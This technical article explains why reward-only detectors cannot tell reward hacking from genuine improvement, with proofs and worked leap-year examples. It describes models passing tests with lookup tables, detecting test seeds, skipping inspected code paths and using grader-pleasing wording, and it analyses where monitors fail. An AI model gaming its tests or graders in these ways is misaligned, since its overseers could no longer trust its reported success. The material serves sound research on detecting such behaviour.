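# Limits on detecting reward exploitation from reward alone

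## What a reward-only detector is asked to tell apart

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Designers choose a reward that a computer can calculate and hope that it measures the intended objective, which is what they want done. Sometimes it does so only roughly, and the system receives reward for behaviour that its designers would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation. A reward-only detector is a rule for spotting exploitation from the rewards alone. The rule may be simple or elaborate, and may involve chance, but it uses no other information about the system's behaviour.

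### Programs that pass the same tests

Suppose a coding model must write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. The intended objective is a function that is right for every year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. Nobody can test every year, so the designers choose four: 1996 and 2000, which are leap years, and 1999 and 2023, which are not. A verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects an answer, runs the model's program on these four years. The reward is 1 if all four answers are right and 0 otherwise.

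Real training code looks much the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short reward function that copies a model's program and a file of tests into a temporary folder and runs the tests. It returns 1.0 if they all pass, and 0.0 if any test fails or the run exceeds the time limit.

At least three different programs earn the reward of 1 on the leap-year task. One implements the full calendar rule. Another, `return year in (1996, 2000)`, is a lookup table of the listed answers and is wrong about 2024. A third, `return year % 4 == 0`, omits the exception for century years and so counts 1900 as a leap year. The last two are accepted errors, meaning that the verifier passes them although they fail the intended objective. The same problem occurs outside code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a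 flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Lookup tables also turn up in practice. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks for coding agents, guards against them because official test suites are often public, and an agent could copy the expected outputs into its program. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found exploits in the training data of an open coding model. One rewarded patch skipped the data path that the test inspected. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table.

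### A flaw in the reward, and the use of the flaw

An objective can be misspecified without a model exploiting it. An objective is misspecified when the reward gives a high score to some behaviour that fails the intended objective. The leap-year suite is misspecified because the lookup program would pass, even if no model ever submits that program. Exploitation is gaining reward through such behaviour, and it starts when a model submits the lookup program and receives a reward of 1. Genuine improvement is a rise in reward that comes from meeting the intended objective better, as when a model whose programs used to crash learns the calendar rule. A model can improve genuinely under a misspecified objective for a whole training run.

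Engineers can look for flaws in a verifier without involving a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many generated inputs, to find the wrong answers verifiers accept, before training begins. Finding exploitation requires evidence about what a particular model did.

Rajan measured both flaws in tests and exploitation of them, but on different data. To find flaws, he had a language model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests attached. He counted a task as hackable if some patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The rate was 22.4% with one attacking model and 57.8% with a stronger one, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The count is also generous, since the stronger attacker's patch went wrong on an input described in the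 bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks. To find exploitation, he examined 873 patches from a model's training data that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. A reviewing model judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes. Further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no human labelled any of the patches. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the difference between the percentages isn't meaningful. Still, a tester who reported the hackability rate as the rate of exploitation would probably have overstated exploitation by a large factor.

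Exploitation in this sense does not require intent. The divide-by-four program may be an honest mistake, but it earns reward for a wrong answer, so training will reinforce it just as it reinforces the lookup table. By contrast, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats a pass that results from incomplete tests as an ordinary false positive, and reserves "reward hacking" for success by an illegitimate method, such as retrieving the original fix from the project's history or editing the tests. Both usages work if the designers say whether the intended objective covers the method as well as the result. For example, a model that copies a correct fix meets the objective "repair the bug" but not "repair the bug yourself". Some of the hacks in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, fail even the visible tests. They earn no reward, so they are at most attempts at exploitation.

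### A formal definition

The formal treatment of the subject starts with Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions, the proxy that the designers compute and the true reward that they care about. A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do, which may involve randomness, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average. The pair is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. With $J_1$ for the proxy, $J_2$ for the true reward and $\Pi$ for the set of available policies, the condition is

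$$\text{there exist } \pi, \pi' \in \Pi \text{ such that } J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \text{ and } J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In the leap-year task, suppose $\pi$ writes the full calendar rule on 60% of attempts and a program that crashes on the rest, while $\pi'$ writes the lookup table on 90% of attempts and a program that crashes on the rest. The average reward from the test suite is higher for $\pi'$, by 0.9 to 0.6. The average true reward, which is given only for a correct function, is higher for $\pi$, by 0.6 to 0. The test suite is hackable because the two rewards rank $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in opposite orders.

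An incomplete reward is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic gets a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than one that cleans the other two rooms.

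That harmless case depends on the robot having only a short list of fixed choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is available, two rewards that each distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their theorem for a finite list of policies: under a mild geometric condition, some proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward and is still unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical and also particularly strict. By this standard nearly any practical test suite is hackable, which is a good reason to distrust test suites but doesn't help determine whether a particular training run exploited one.

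The definition also requires the true reward to fall, so it leaves out exploitation that keeps the true reward unchanged, a case that matters for detection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a change to a model's instructions that raised one of its pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had only adopted vocabulary that the grader, another language model, favoured. The system's precision at its actual job, identifying defects, stayed the same, so the whole gain was exploitation.

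### Why anyone would use the reward alone

A reward-only detector has to tell, from the score alone, whether a rise comes from better answers or from exploitation of the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard when a language model does the grading, because the true quality of an answer is usually unobservable and only the score can be plotted.

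Training already produces the rewards that a reward-only detector needs. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source tool for training language models, routinely logs the average reward and its standard deviation. Reading these rewards costs nothing extra, whereas *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) estimates that having a strong language model read every transcript costs very roughly one US cent each, or $10,000 for a million attempts. The paper's own alternative, a small model that also reads transcripts, costs about a dollar for the same million. Rewards also have the same form for every task, so a detector that reads only rewards could in principle move from coding to medical advice without modification, whereas one that reads programs has to be able to interpret them.

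One such detector is the *Reward hacking proxy* in rlwatch, a package for monitoring training runs. It raises a warning when the variance of the rewards exceeds three times its early baseline, and a critical alert at six times. It can also test whether the rewards have split into two clusters. The reasoning is that when a model discovers a hack, some attempts use it and others do not, so the rewards spread out or form two clusters.

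This reasoning has a problem when the reward is pass-or-fail. If a share $p$ of attempts pass, the variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$, so it contains no information beyond the pass rate. If the coding model goes from passing 5% of the time to passing 50% of the time, the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, a factor of about 5.3, and the warning fires whether the model has learned the calendar rule or learned to write lookup tables. The documentation suggests a higher threshold for rewards of this kind, but that makes the alarm rarer in both cases. rlwatch's advice after an alarm is to look at what the model is writing, which is good advice but requires evidence other than the rewards.

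### Measuring a detector

To judge a detector, we need cases whose true status we already know. The ten programs below all passed the leap-year tests. A hypothetical detector that reads the program text gave each one a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Program | True status | Reward | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | exploited | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | exploited | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | genuine | 1 | 0.7 |
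| D | exploited | 1 | 0.6 |
| E | genuine | 1 | 0.5 |
| F | exploited | 1 | 0.5 |
| G | genuine | 1 | 0.4 |
| H | genuine | 1 | 0.3 |
| I | genuine | 1 | 0.2 |
| J | genuine | 1 | 0.1 |

The user picks a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. At 0.6, the detector flags A, B, C and D. The detection rate is the share of exploited cases that it flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine cases that it flags, here one of six, or about 17%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 80%. Balanced accuracy, which the scikit-learn software library computes with *balanced_accuracy_score*, averages the share of each group that the detector gets right, so the two groups count equally regardless of size. Here it is the average of 75% and 83%, or about 79%.

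At a threshold of 0.8, the detector catches half the exploited programs with no false alarms, and at 0.5 it catches all of them but wrongly flags a third of the genuine ones. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets this number, for medical tests, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count half. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an exploited and a genuine program. The exploited program scores higher in 21 pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 21.5/24, or about 0.90.

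Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ substantially at the threshold used in practice. On one test set, Belenky and colleagues' small model had an AUROC of 0.947, and a large model acting as judge had 0.951. With the false-alarm rate held to 5%, the small model caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%.

A reward-only detector given the same ten programs receives only ten copies of the number 1. If it assigns every program the same score, all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5. If it flags programs at random, say 30% of them, then on average it flags 30% of the exploited ones and 30% of the genuine ones. This is chance level, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 0.5. *%diag_test*, software for evaluating medical tests, also describes an AUROC of 0.5 as a sign that a test's results are either random or constant.

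Chance level is 50% balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on exploiting and genuine cases. Plain accuracy can be much higher than 50% for a useless detector when exploitation is rare. Rajan's 873 rewarded patches include 60 wrong fixes. If the other 813 are counted as genuine, a detector that never flags anything has 93% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, because it is right on none of the wrong fixes and all of the genuine ones. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common exploitation is, since each is measured within one group. But the mix of the two groups still matters to whoever reviews the flagged cases, because it affects how many of them are false alarms. If a detector caught 83% of the wrong fixes at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 50 of the 60 wrong patches and about 41 good ones.

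If exploitation and genuine improvement produce the same distribution of rewards and reward sequences, no detector that sees only rewards can do better than chance. Its detection rate will equal its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and a better algorithm or more labelled examples would not change this. If the distributions differ, the total variation distance between them is the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

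## Listing what the detector sees and the explanations that fit it

Whether this limit applies to a detector depends on its inputs and the question it has to answer, so the first step is to write both down.

The smallest input a detector can receive is one reward, such as the 1 that a leap-year program earned. A monitoring tool usually has a sequence of rewards from a training run. A detector with deeper access can also receive the prompts (the task descriptions given to the model) and the model's answers. The largest input is everything that training produces, including the model's parameters at each step, the probabilities it gave to its answers, and the gradients, which are the directions in which training adjusted the parameters. A detector that reads answers uses more than reward, but a version of the limit can still apply to it.

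An engineer might want to know whether any exploitation occurred, which calls for a single alarm about the whole run. They might want to know which of the rewarded answers are exploited, which calls for a label on each one. Or they might want to reduce exploitation without losing correct answers, which calls for a change to training. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others. For example, an engineer may know that half of the accepted programs are wrong without knowing which ones.

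### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose a detector receives the rewards from ten attempts at the leap-year task and must decide whether the model is exploiting the tests. Consider two worlds. In the honest world, the model writes the full calendar rule on 60% of attempts and a crashing program on the other 40%, so every rewarded answer is correct. In the exploited world, it writes the calendar rule on 30% of attempts, the lookup table on 30%, and a crashing program on 40%, so half of the rewarded answers are wrong.

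Each attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in both worlds. If the attempts are independent, any particular sequence of ten rewards with $k$ passes has probability $0.6^k \times 0.4^{10-k}$, so the record has the same distribution in both worlds.

If the detector raises an alarm when at least eight attempts pass, it does so in about 17% of runs in the exploited world, which is the detection rate, and in about 17% of runs in the honest world, which is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates by the same amount. If the detector also raises an alarm on a random tenth of the remaining runs, both rates rise to about 25%.

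The general proof takes one line. Let $\delta(r)$ be the probability that the detector raises an alarm when it receives the record $r$, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the record in the honest and exploited worlds. If $P_0 = P_1$, then

$$\text{detection rate} = \sum_r P_1(r)\,\delta(r) = \sum_r P_0(r)\,\delta(r) = \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

A deterministic detector is the case where $\delta(r)$ is always 0 or 1. The equation also covers a neural network trained on a million labelled runs, because the network is still some function $\delta$. A detector's miss rate, the share of exploited runs it misses, is one minus its detection rate, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate always add up to 1.

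*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a single score on any numerical scale. It addresses a flaw in how some training systems pass answers to a reward model, a neural network that scores them. Language models handle text as numbered fragments called tokens. If the system passes on the token numbers unchanged, and the reward model numbers its tokens differently, it scores a different text from the one a user would read. The model being trained can then learn to produce token numbers that score well while the readable text is poor. Tian and colleagues call the score of the properly converted text the canonical reward.

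Their construction starts from any distribution of scores $P$ and any positive number $B$. In both worlds, the observed reward is a score $Y$ drawn from $P$. The canonical reward is $Y$ in the clean world and $Y - B$ in the attacked world. Since $B$ can be any size, the observed reward doesn't limit how much worse the exploited answers are. Because the observed reward has the same distribution in both worlds, Tian and colleagues conclude that no detector can have both zero false alarms in the clean world and zero misses in the attacked one. The equation above is stronger, since it implies that any detector has the same alarm rate in both worlds. Tian and colleagues also note that clipping the reward, taking medians or rescaling by the mean and standard deviation can't help, because the result is still a function of the same number.

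The theorem concerns a detector that doesn't know how good answers score, since that information comes from outside the run. It can seem wrong in practice because an observer may have that information. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, training a model on the exploitable score raised its average from −1.9 to 9.6, while the reference answers scored 8.9. Someone who knew the reference score might well have been suspicious of 9.6. The remedy Tian and colleagues propose, scoring each answer a second time in its canonical form, also gives the detector an additional input.

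### The same answers under a different standard

A detector that receives the programs could tell the honest leap-year world from the exploited one, because only one of the two worlds contains lookup tables. The argument extends to such a detector only if the two worlds contain the same answers and differ in which answers count as correct.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already used a construction of this kind. In its model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function for each state turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there. The agent knows which states it has visited, what it did and what rewards it observed, but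 it never observes a true reward.

Write $\dot R(s)$ for the true reward in state $s$ and $C_s$ for the corruption function there. For any such world, Everitt and colleagues build a flipped partner:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

The observed reward in the flipped world is $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, the same as before, because the two flips cancel. States that were good are now bad, but any agent will observe the same things with the same probabilities, so it will act the same way.

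The theorem that follows measures how well an agent acts by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible agent that knows which world it is in. Suppose the robot has ten time steps to divide between showering and baking cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 per step for both. In one world, baking is truly worth 1 per step and showering is worth 0. In the flipped world, these values are reversed. A robot that showers for $k$ steps earns $10 - k$ in the first world and $k$ in the flipped one. The best plan for each world earns 10, so the robot's regrets are $k$ and $10 - k$, and the larger of these is at least 5. Dividing the time equally gives a regret of 5 in both worlds, which is half the worst possible regret of 10, and no plan can guarantee less.

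The same reasoning works for any number of steps $t$. A policy's total true rewards in a world and its flipped partner add up to $t$. If the best and worst achievable totals in the original world are $M$ and $m$, the best achievable total in the flipped world is $t - m$. The policy's two regrets therefore add up to $M + (t - m) - t = M - m$, so at least one is at least half of $M - m$. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this result a no-free-lunch theorem.

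They describe this as unsurprising, since without limits on corruption, observed reward has effectively no connection to true reward. That's fair, but the proof needs only one world where a lot is at stake and its flipped partner, which is much less than unlimited corruption.

### The whole training record

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the argument to how companies now train language models on mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier gives each answer a reward $R$ of 0 or 1. A correctness rule $c$ assigns 1 to answers that meet the intended objective and 0 to the rest. The detector, which they call the monitor, can use the entire training record: prompts, answers, rewards, parameters, probabilities, gradients and anything calculated from these.

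The results assume that the verifier stays fixed during training, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that the record contains no other feedback about correctness. Comparisons between two correctness rules also keep the prompts, the initial model and the training algorithm the same. A correctness rule is compatible with the verifier if it counts every rejected answer as incorrect, however it classifies the accepted answers.

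With three accepted leap-year programs there are $2^3 = 8$ compatible rules. Three of them matter for the proofs:

| Program | Reward $R$ | Passing the tests is enough ($c = R$) | The calendar decides ($c_1$) | The calendar reversed ($c_2 = R - c_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calendar rule | 1 | correct | correct | wrong |
| Lookup table | 1 | correct | wrong | correct |
| Divisible by 4 | 1 | correct | wrong | correct |
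| Program that crashes | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

**Detecting exploitation (Proposition 4.1).** No accepted answer is wrong under the correctness rule $c = R$, but under a rule such as $c_1$ the model sometimes produces accepted errors. Two training runs, one under each rule, can start from the same model and use the same random choices. Both runs then draw the same prompt, and the model writes the same answer. The verifier gives the same reward because it doesn't use the correctness rule, so the training algorithm makes the same update. The next step therefore starts from identical models, and by induction the two records are identical at every step. This is true for every set of random choices, so the record has the same distribution under both rules. The monitor's detection rate under $c_1$ therefore equals its false-alarm rate under $c = R$, even if the monitor makes random choices.

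**Identifying the exploited answers (Proposition 4.2).** Suppose someone tells the monitor that the model has exploited the tests. That rules out $c = R$, but both $c_1$ and the reversed rule $c_2$ remain, and these two rules disagree about every accepted answer. If the monitor labels the lookup table "correct" with probability 0.3, it is wrong with probability 0.3 under $c_1$ and 0.7 under $c_2$. The two error probabilities always add to 1, so at least one is at least one half. The proposition requires that, under some compatible rule, the model produces both correct answers and accepted errors with positive probability.

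**Reducing exploitation selectively (Proposition 4.3).** A controller uses the training record to adjust the updates. Moya and colleagues require it to make accepted errors less probable without making correct answers less probable, as long as the model has any chance of producing an accepted error. Under $c_1$, the lookup table and the divide-by-four program must become less probable overall, and the calendar rule must not. $c_2$ reverses these requirements. The controller makes the same update in both cases because the record is the same, and no update can meet both sets of requirements. Therefore, no controller can guarantee success under every compatible rule.

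Some safeguards can still help. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the divergence is $K$, the probability of an accepted error differs from its starting value by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to ten percentage points. But the probability could rise or fall within that limit, and if it was high in the starting model, a small divergence keeps it high.

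#### One training run, scored twice

Moya and colleagues illustrate the detection result with a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which the system chooses one answer to each prompt and immediately gets a reward. Each of the eight prompts has 48 possible answers: 16 correct answers, 16 errors that the verifier accepts and 16 answers that it rejects. At the start, the system is equally likely to choose from each group, so the verifier accepts two thirds of its answers.

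The system was trained on the verifier's reward, and the same run was then scored under two correctness rules. Under $c = R$, which counts every accepted answer as correct, the share of correct answers starts at two thirds and rises with the reward. Under the rule that counts one group of accepted answers as errors, it starts at one third and falls. Someone with only the training record could not tell whether correctness had risen or fallen.

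The result is the same when a small neural network chooses the answers. In that version, 30% of the accepted answers are errors at the start. The share of correct answers rises throughout under $c = R$ and under the reversed rule, but under the remaining rule it eventually falls.

These runs show that one record can fit both steady progress and steady decline. They don't test the theorem in the usual sense, because the correctness rules are applied only after training, so the records were bound to be identical.

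Another bandit experiment added gradient regularization, a penalty that discourages settling where small parameter changes have a large effect on reward. Without the penalty, training never reduced errors selectively under $c_1$ but always did under $c_2$. With the largest penalty, it did so less than a quarter of the time under $c_1$ and never under $c_2$. Adjusting the penalty changed which rule benefited, but no update satisfied both.

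Assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer simplifies the proofs but isn't essential. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, more correctness rules become possible, and the indistinguishable ones are still among them. The most important assumption is that the record contains no other feedback about correctness. Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add such feedback by auditing some of the accepted answers.

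### Knowledge that rules explanations out

The reversed rule in the table is absurd because it counts a program as wrong for getting every leap year right. Anyone who knows the calendar would reject both that rule and the idea that passing four tests is enough. That leaves only the calendar rule, so they can read an accepted program and decide whether it is an accepted error.

That is consistent with the theorem. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor succeeds under every correctness rule that fits the record. They also state that a monitor may succeed under a particular rule, and that knowledge of the task can rule out the alternatives the proofs need. A judge who knows what correct code looks like has such knowledge, even if given only the prompt and the answer.

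*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with rewards above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The language model GPT-4, given only the text, gave them average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. This shows that a judge can find a large difference between answers whose rewards are nearly the same. The difference in reward is small because of how the researchers selected the answers, so it isn't evidence that rewards are usually this uninformative. The average scores also don't show how often the judge would correctly identify an exploitative answer.

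The *EvilGenie* benchmark gave its judges a programming problem and the final program. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, made more errors when the standard of correctness was unclear. On 145 problems with clear requirements, attempted by two coding agents, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid outputs, it made four errors in 18 submissions. Nearly all of these errors were in borderline cases where its verdict was defensible.

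The data contain only 12 confirmed hacks. People reviewed the submissions that an automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the others, so the count of misses could leave out hacks that escaped every method. The agents also cheated far more often on the ambiguous problems, which gave the judge more chances to be wrong. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the theorem, because the judge has less information for ruling out explanations when the instructions don't settle what counts as correct.

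Knowing the standard helps a detector only if it can see answers to apply the standard to. Suppose an engineer builds the complete calendar rule into a reward-only detector. The detector still receives only ten rewards, and the honest and exploited worlds still produce them with the same probabilities. Both worlds are plausible, since both use the ordinary calendar rather than the absurd reversed rule. The objection that impossibility proofs rely on far-fetched alternatives therefore has some force for detectors that read answers, but not for those that see only rewards.

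#### Whether a general principle could replace knowledge of the task

Without a description of the task, a detector may not be able to rule out strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined this idea for the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. A person who chooses the best actions according to a set of preferences behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite preferences and always chooses the worst actions. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because describing it takes only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some degenerate explanations, such as one in which the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed list of actions, are simpler than any reasonable account of human preferences.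 They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, about what is good or rational, that observation alone can't supply.

The same difficulty arises with verifiers. One subtraction turns a correctness rule $c_1$ into the reversed rule $R - c_1$. The shortest description of a correctness rule, given the test suite, is the suite itself, so a detector that preferred simple explanations would tend to favour $c = R$, under which exploitation never happens.

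The older no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning have prompted a similar debate about how much such results prove. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with a forecaster who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an average error of one half.

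Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to that last step. Giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that the past contains no information about the future, so it isn't surprising that nobody can learn. They think the theorems show that no method succeeds on data alone in every situation. Many standard methods also take a model, which is a stated set of assumptions about the problem, and can be justified relative to it.

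Their objection to averaging does not affect the two-explanations proof, which compares two particular worlds and assigns no probabilities to the others. But their proposal applies well to detectors. A developer who claims that a detector works should say which explanations of the record the detector treats as impossible, and why.

#### How much knowledge is enough

An agent can know that at most a few states have corrupt rewards and still perform badly because it can't find out which ones. Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of worlds, each with no more than two corrupt states, where even an agent that takes possible corruption into account does almost as badly as possible. With ten suspect states, its worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

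The agent can rule out more explanations if it can also observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state gives corrupt readings. An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If it observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead read both rewards from each state, it might get 0 for A and 1 for B both times. For either value to be false, both states would have to give corrupt readings. The agent knows that at most one does, so it can conclude that the true rewards are 0 and 1. More generally, if at most $q$ states give corrupt readings, the agent can trust a majority vote of more than $2q$ states, or a single reading from a state it knows to be safe.

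A reward-only detector has no second reading of this kind, so only knowledge about the rewards themselves could help it. If engineers have good reason to believe that their coding model can write the full calendar rule on at most 30% of attempts, they can rule out the honest world with its 60% pass rate. A run in which eight out of ten programs pass is then evidence of exploitation, even though the detector has not seen the programs.

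## Calculating the best possible error rates from two reward distributions

The overlap between the reward distributions of genuine and exploited work limits how well a reward-only detector can distinguish the two kinds of work. Anyone who knows both distributions can calculate the best error rates possible for such a detector before building one.

One coding model might learn to solve its tasks and pass the tests on 80% of attempts, while another learns to exploit the tests and passes on 90%. A detector receives the reward from a single attempt and must decide which model made that attempt.

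### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of rewards from genuine work and $P_1$ for the distribution from exploitation. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \max_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r |P_1(r) - P_0(r)|.$$

An event $A$ is any set of rewards, such as "the reward is 1". In the example, the probabilities of a pass and of a fail each differ by 0.10, so the TV is 0.10. The sum on the right adds both differences to get 0.20. It is halved because any excess probability $P_1$ has at some rewards is matched by an equal shortfall at others, and the sum counts both.

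The proof that TV limits every detector extends the one-line argument for identical distributions. Let $\delta(r)$ again be the probability that the detector raises an alarm when it receives reward $r$. Then

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} = \sum_r \delta(r)\,[P_1(r) - P_0(r)].$$

Since $\delta(r)$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $\delta(r) = 1$ wherever $P_1(r)$ exceeds $P_0(r)$, and $\delta(r) = 0$ wherever it is smaller. The sum is then the total excess of $P_1$ over $P_0$, which is the TV. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the TV. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, so

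$$\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

For rewards on a continuous scale, integrals replace the sums. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.10, the two error rates add up to at least 0.90, so no detector has a balanced accuracy above 0.55.

Statisticians call the first inequality Le Cam's lemma. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues prove it in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) for detectors that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. Tian and colleagues use it for detectors that compare two scores of the same answer. The proof does not depend on what the numbers or texts represent.

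The inequality can also be used to check a detector's claimed error rates. A detector can catch a share $D$ of exploited cases with a false-alarm rate of $F$ only if the TV between its inputs for exploited and honest cases is at least $D - F$. The small transcript-reading model that Belenky and colleagues tested caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. If those rates hold beyond the test set, the TV between transcripts of hacked and honest attempts is at least 0.78. A detector given only a pass-or-fail reward could match that performance only if the pass rates of hacked and honest attempts differed by at least 78 percentage points.

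An engineer rarely knows $P_0$ and $P_1$ exactly, and estimating them from data is a separate problem. If a detector must work for several possible pairs of distributions, the inequality applies to each pair, so the closest pair limits the detector's guaranteed performance. The TV distance is zero for the two leap-year worlds with the same pass rate.

### The test that reaches the limit

The proof shows how to build the best detector. For each possible reward, calculate the likelihood ratio

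$$L(r) = \frac{P_1(r)}{P_0(r)},$$

which is how many times more probable the reward is under exploitation than under genuine work. Raise an alarm when the ratio is above 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for a pass and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for a fail, so the best detector flags every pass. It has a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 80% and a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, exactly the limit. It is also a detector that nobody would want to use, since it accuses the honest model four times out of five.

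A user who can't accept so many false alarms can raise the threshold on the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that the ROC curve for the likelihood ratio therefore lies on or above the curve for any other score. When the reward takes only a few values, the detector may have to make some choices at random to reach a particular false-alarm rate. To bring the rate down to 5% in the example, it flags one pass in sixteen at random, since 0.8/16 = 0.05. It then detects 0.9/16, or about 5.6%, of the exploited attempts.

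The best detector sometimes flags middle rewards instead of high ones. Suppose a grader gives scores of low, middle and high. Genuine answers receive them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and exploited answers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, perhaps because one memorised template always earns about the same score. Both groups have the same average, and a detector that ranks answers by their score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The likelihood ratio of exploited to genuine answers is 2 for a middle score and one third for the others. A detector that flags middle scores catches 80% of exploited answers with a 40% false-alarm rate, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. Rewards may therefore help detect exploitation even when a plot of average reward shows no difference.

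*Detecting weighted hidden cliques* (2025), which studies how to find a hidden group of connected points in a random network, writes the smallest possible sum of the two error rates in terms of this ratio:

$$1 - \mathrm{TV} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_0\,|L - 1|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over genuine cases. In the pass-rate example, the ratio differs from 1 by 0.125 on the 80% of genuine attempts that pass and by 0.5 on the 20% that fail. The average difference is 0.20, and half of that is the TV of 0.10. TV therefore measures how far the likelihood ratio typically is from 1, and it is zero only when every possible reward has a ratio of 1.

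If a record has too many possible values to sum over, the same paper bounds the smallest sum of error rates using the average square root of the ratio, $B = \mathbb{E}_0\sqrt{L}$. The sum lies between $1 - \sqrt{1 - B^2}$ and $B$. Here $B$ is about 0.990, so the sum is between 0.859 and 0.990. The true value, 0.90, is within this range, but the range is wide.

### A limit on AUROC

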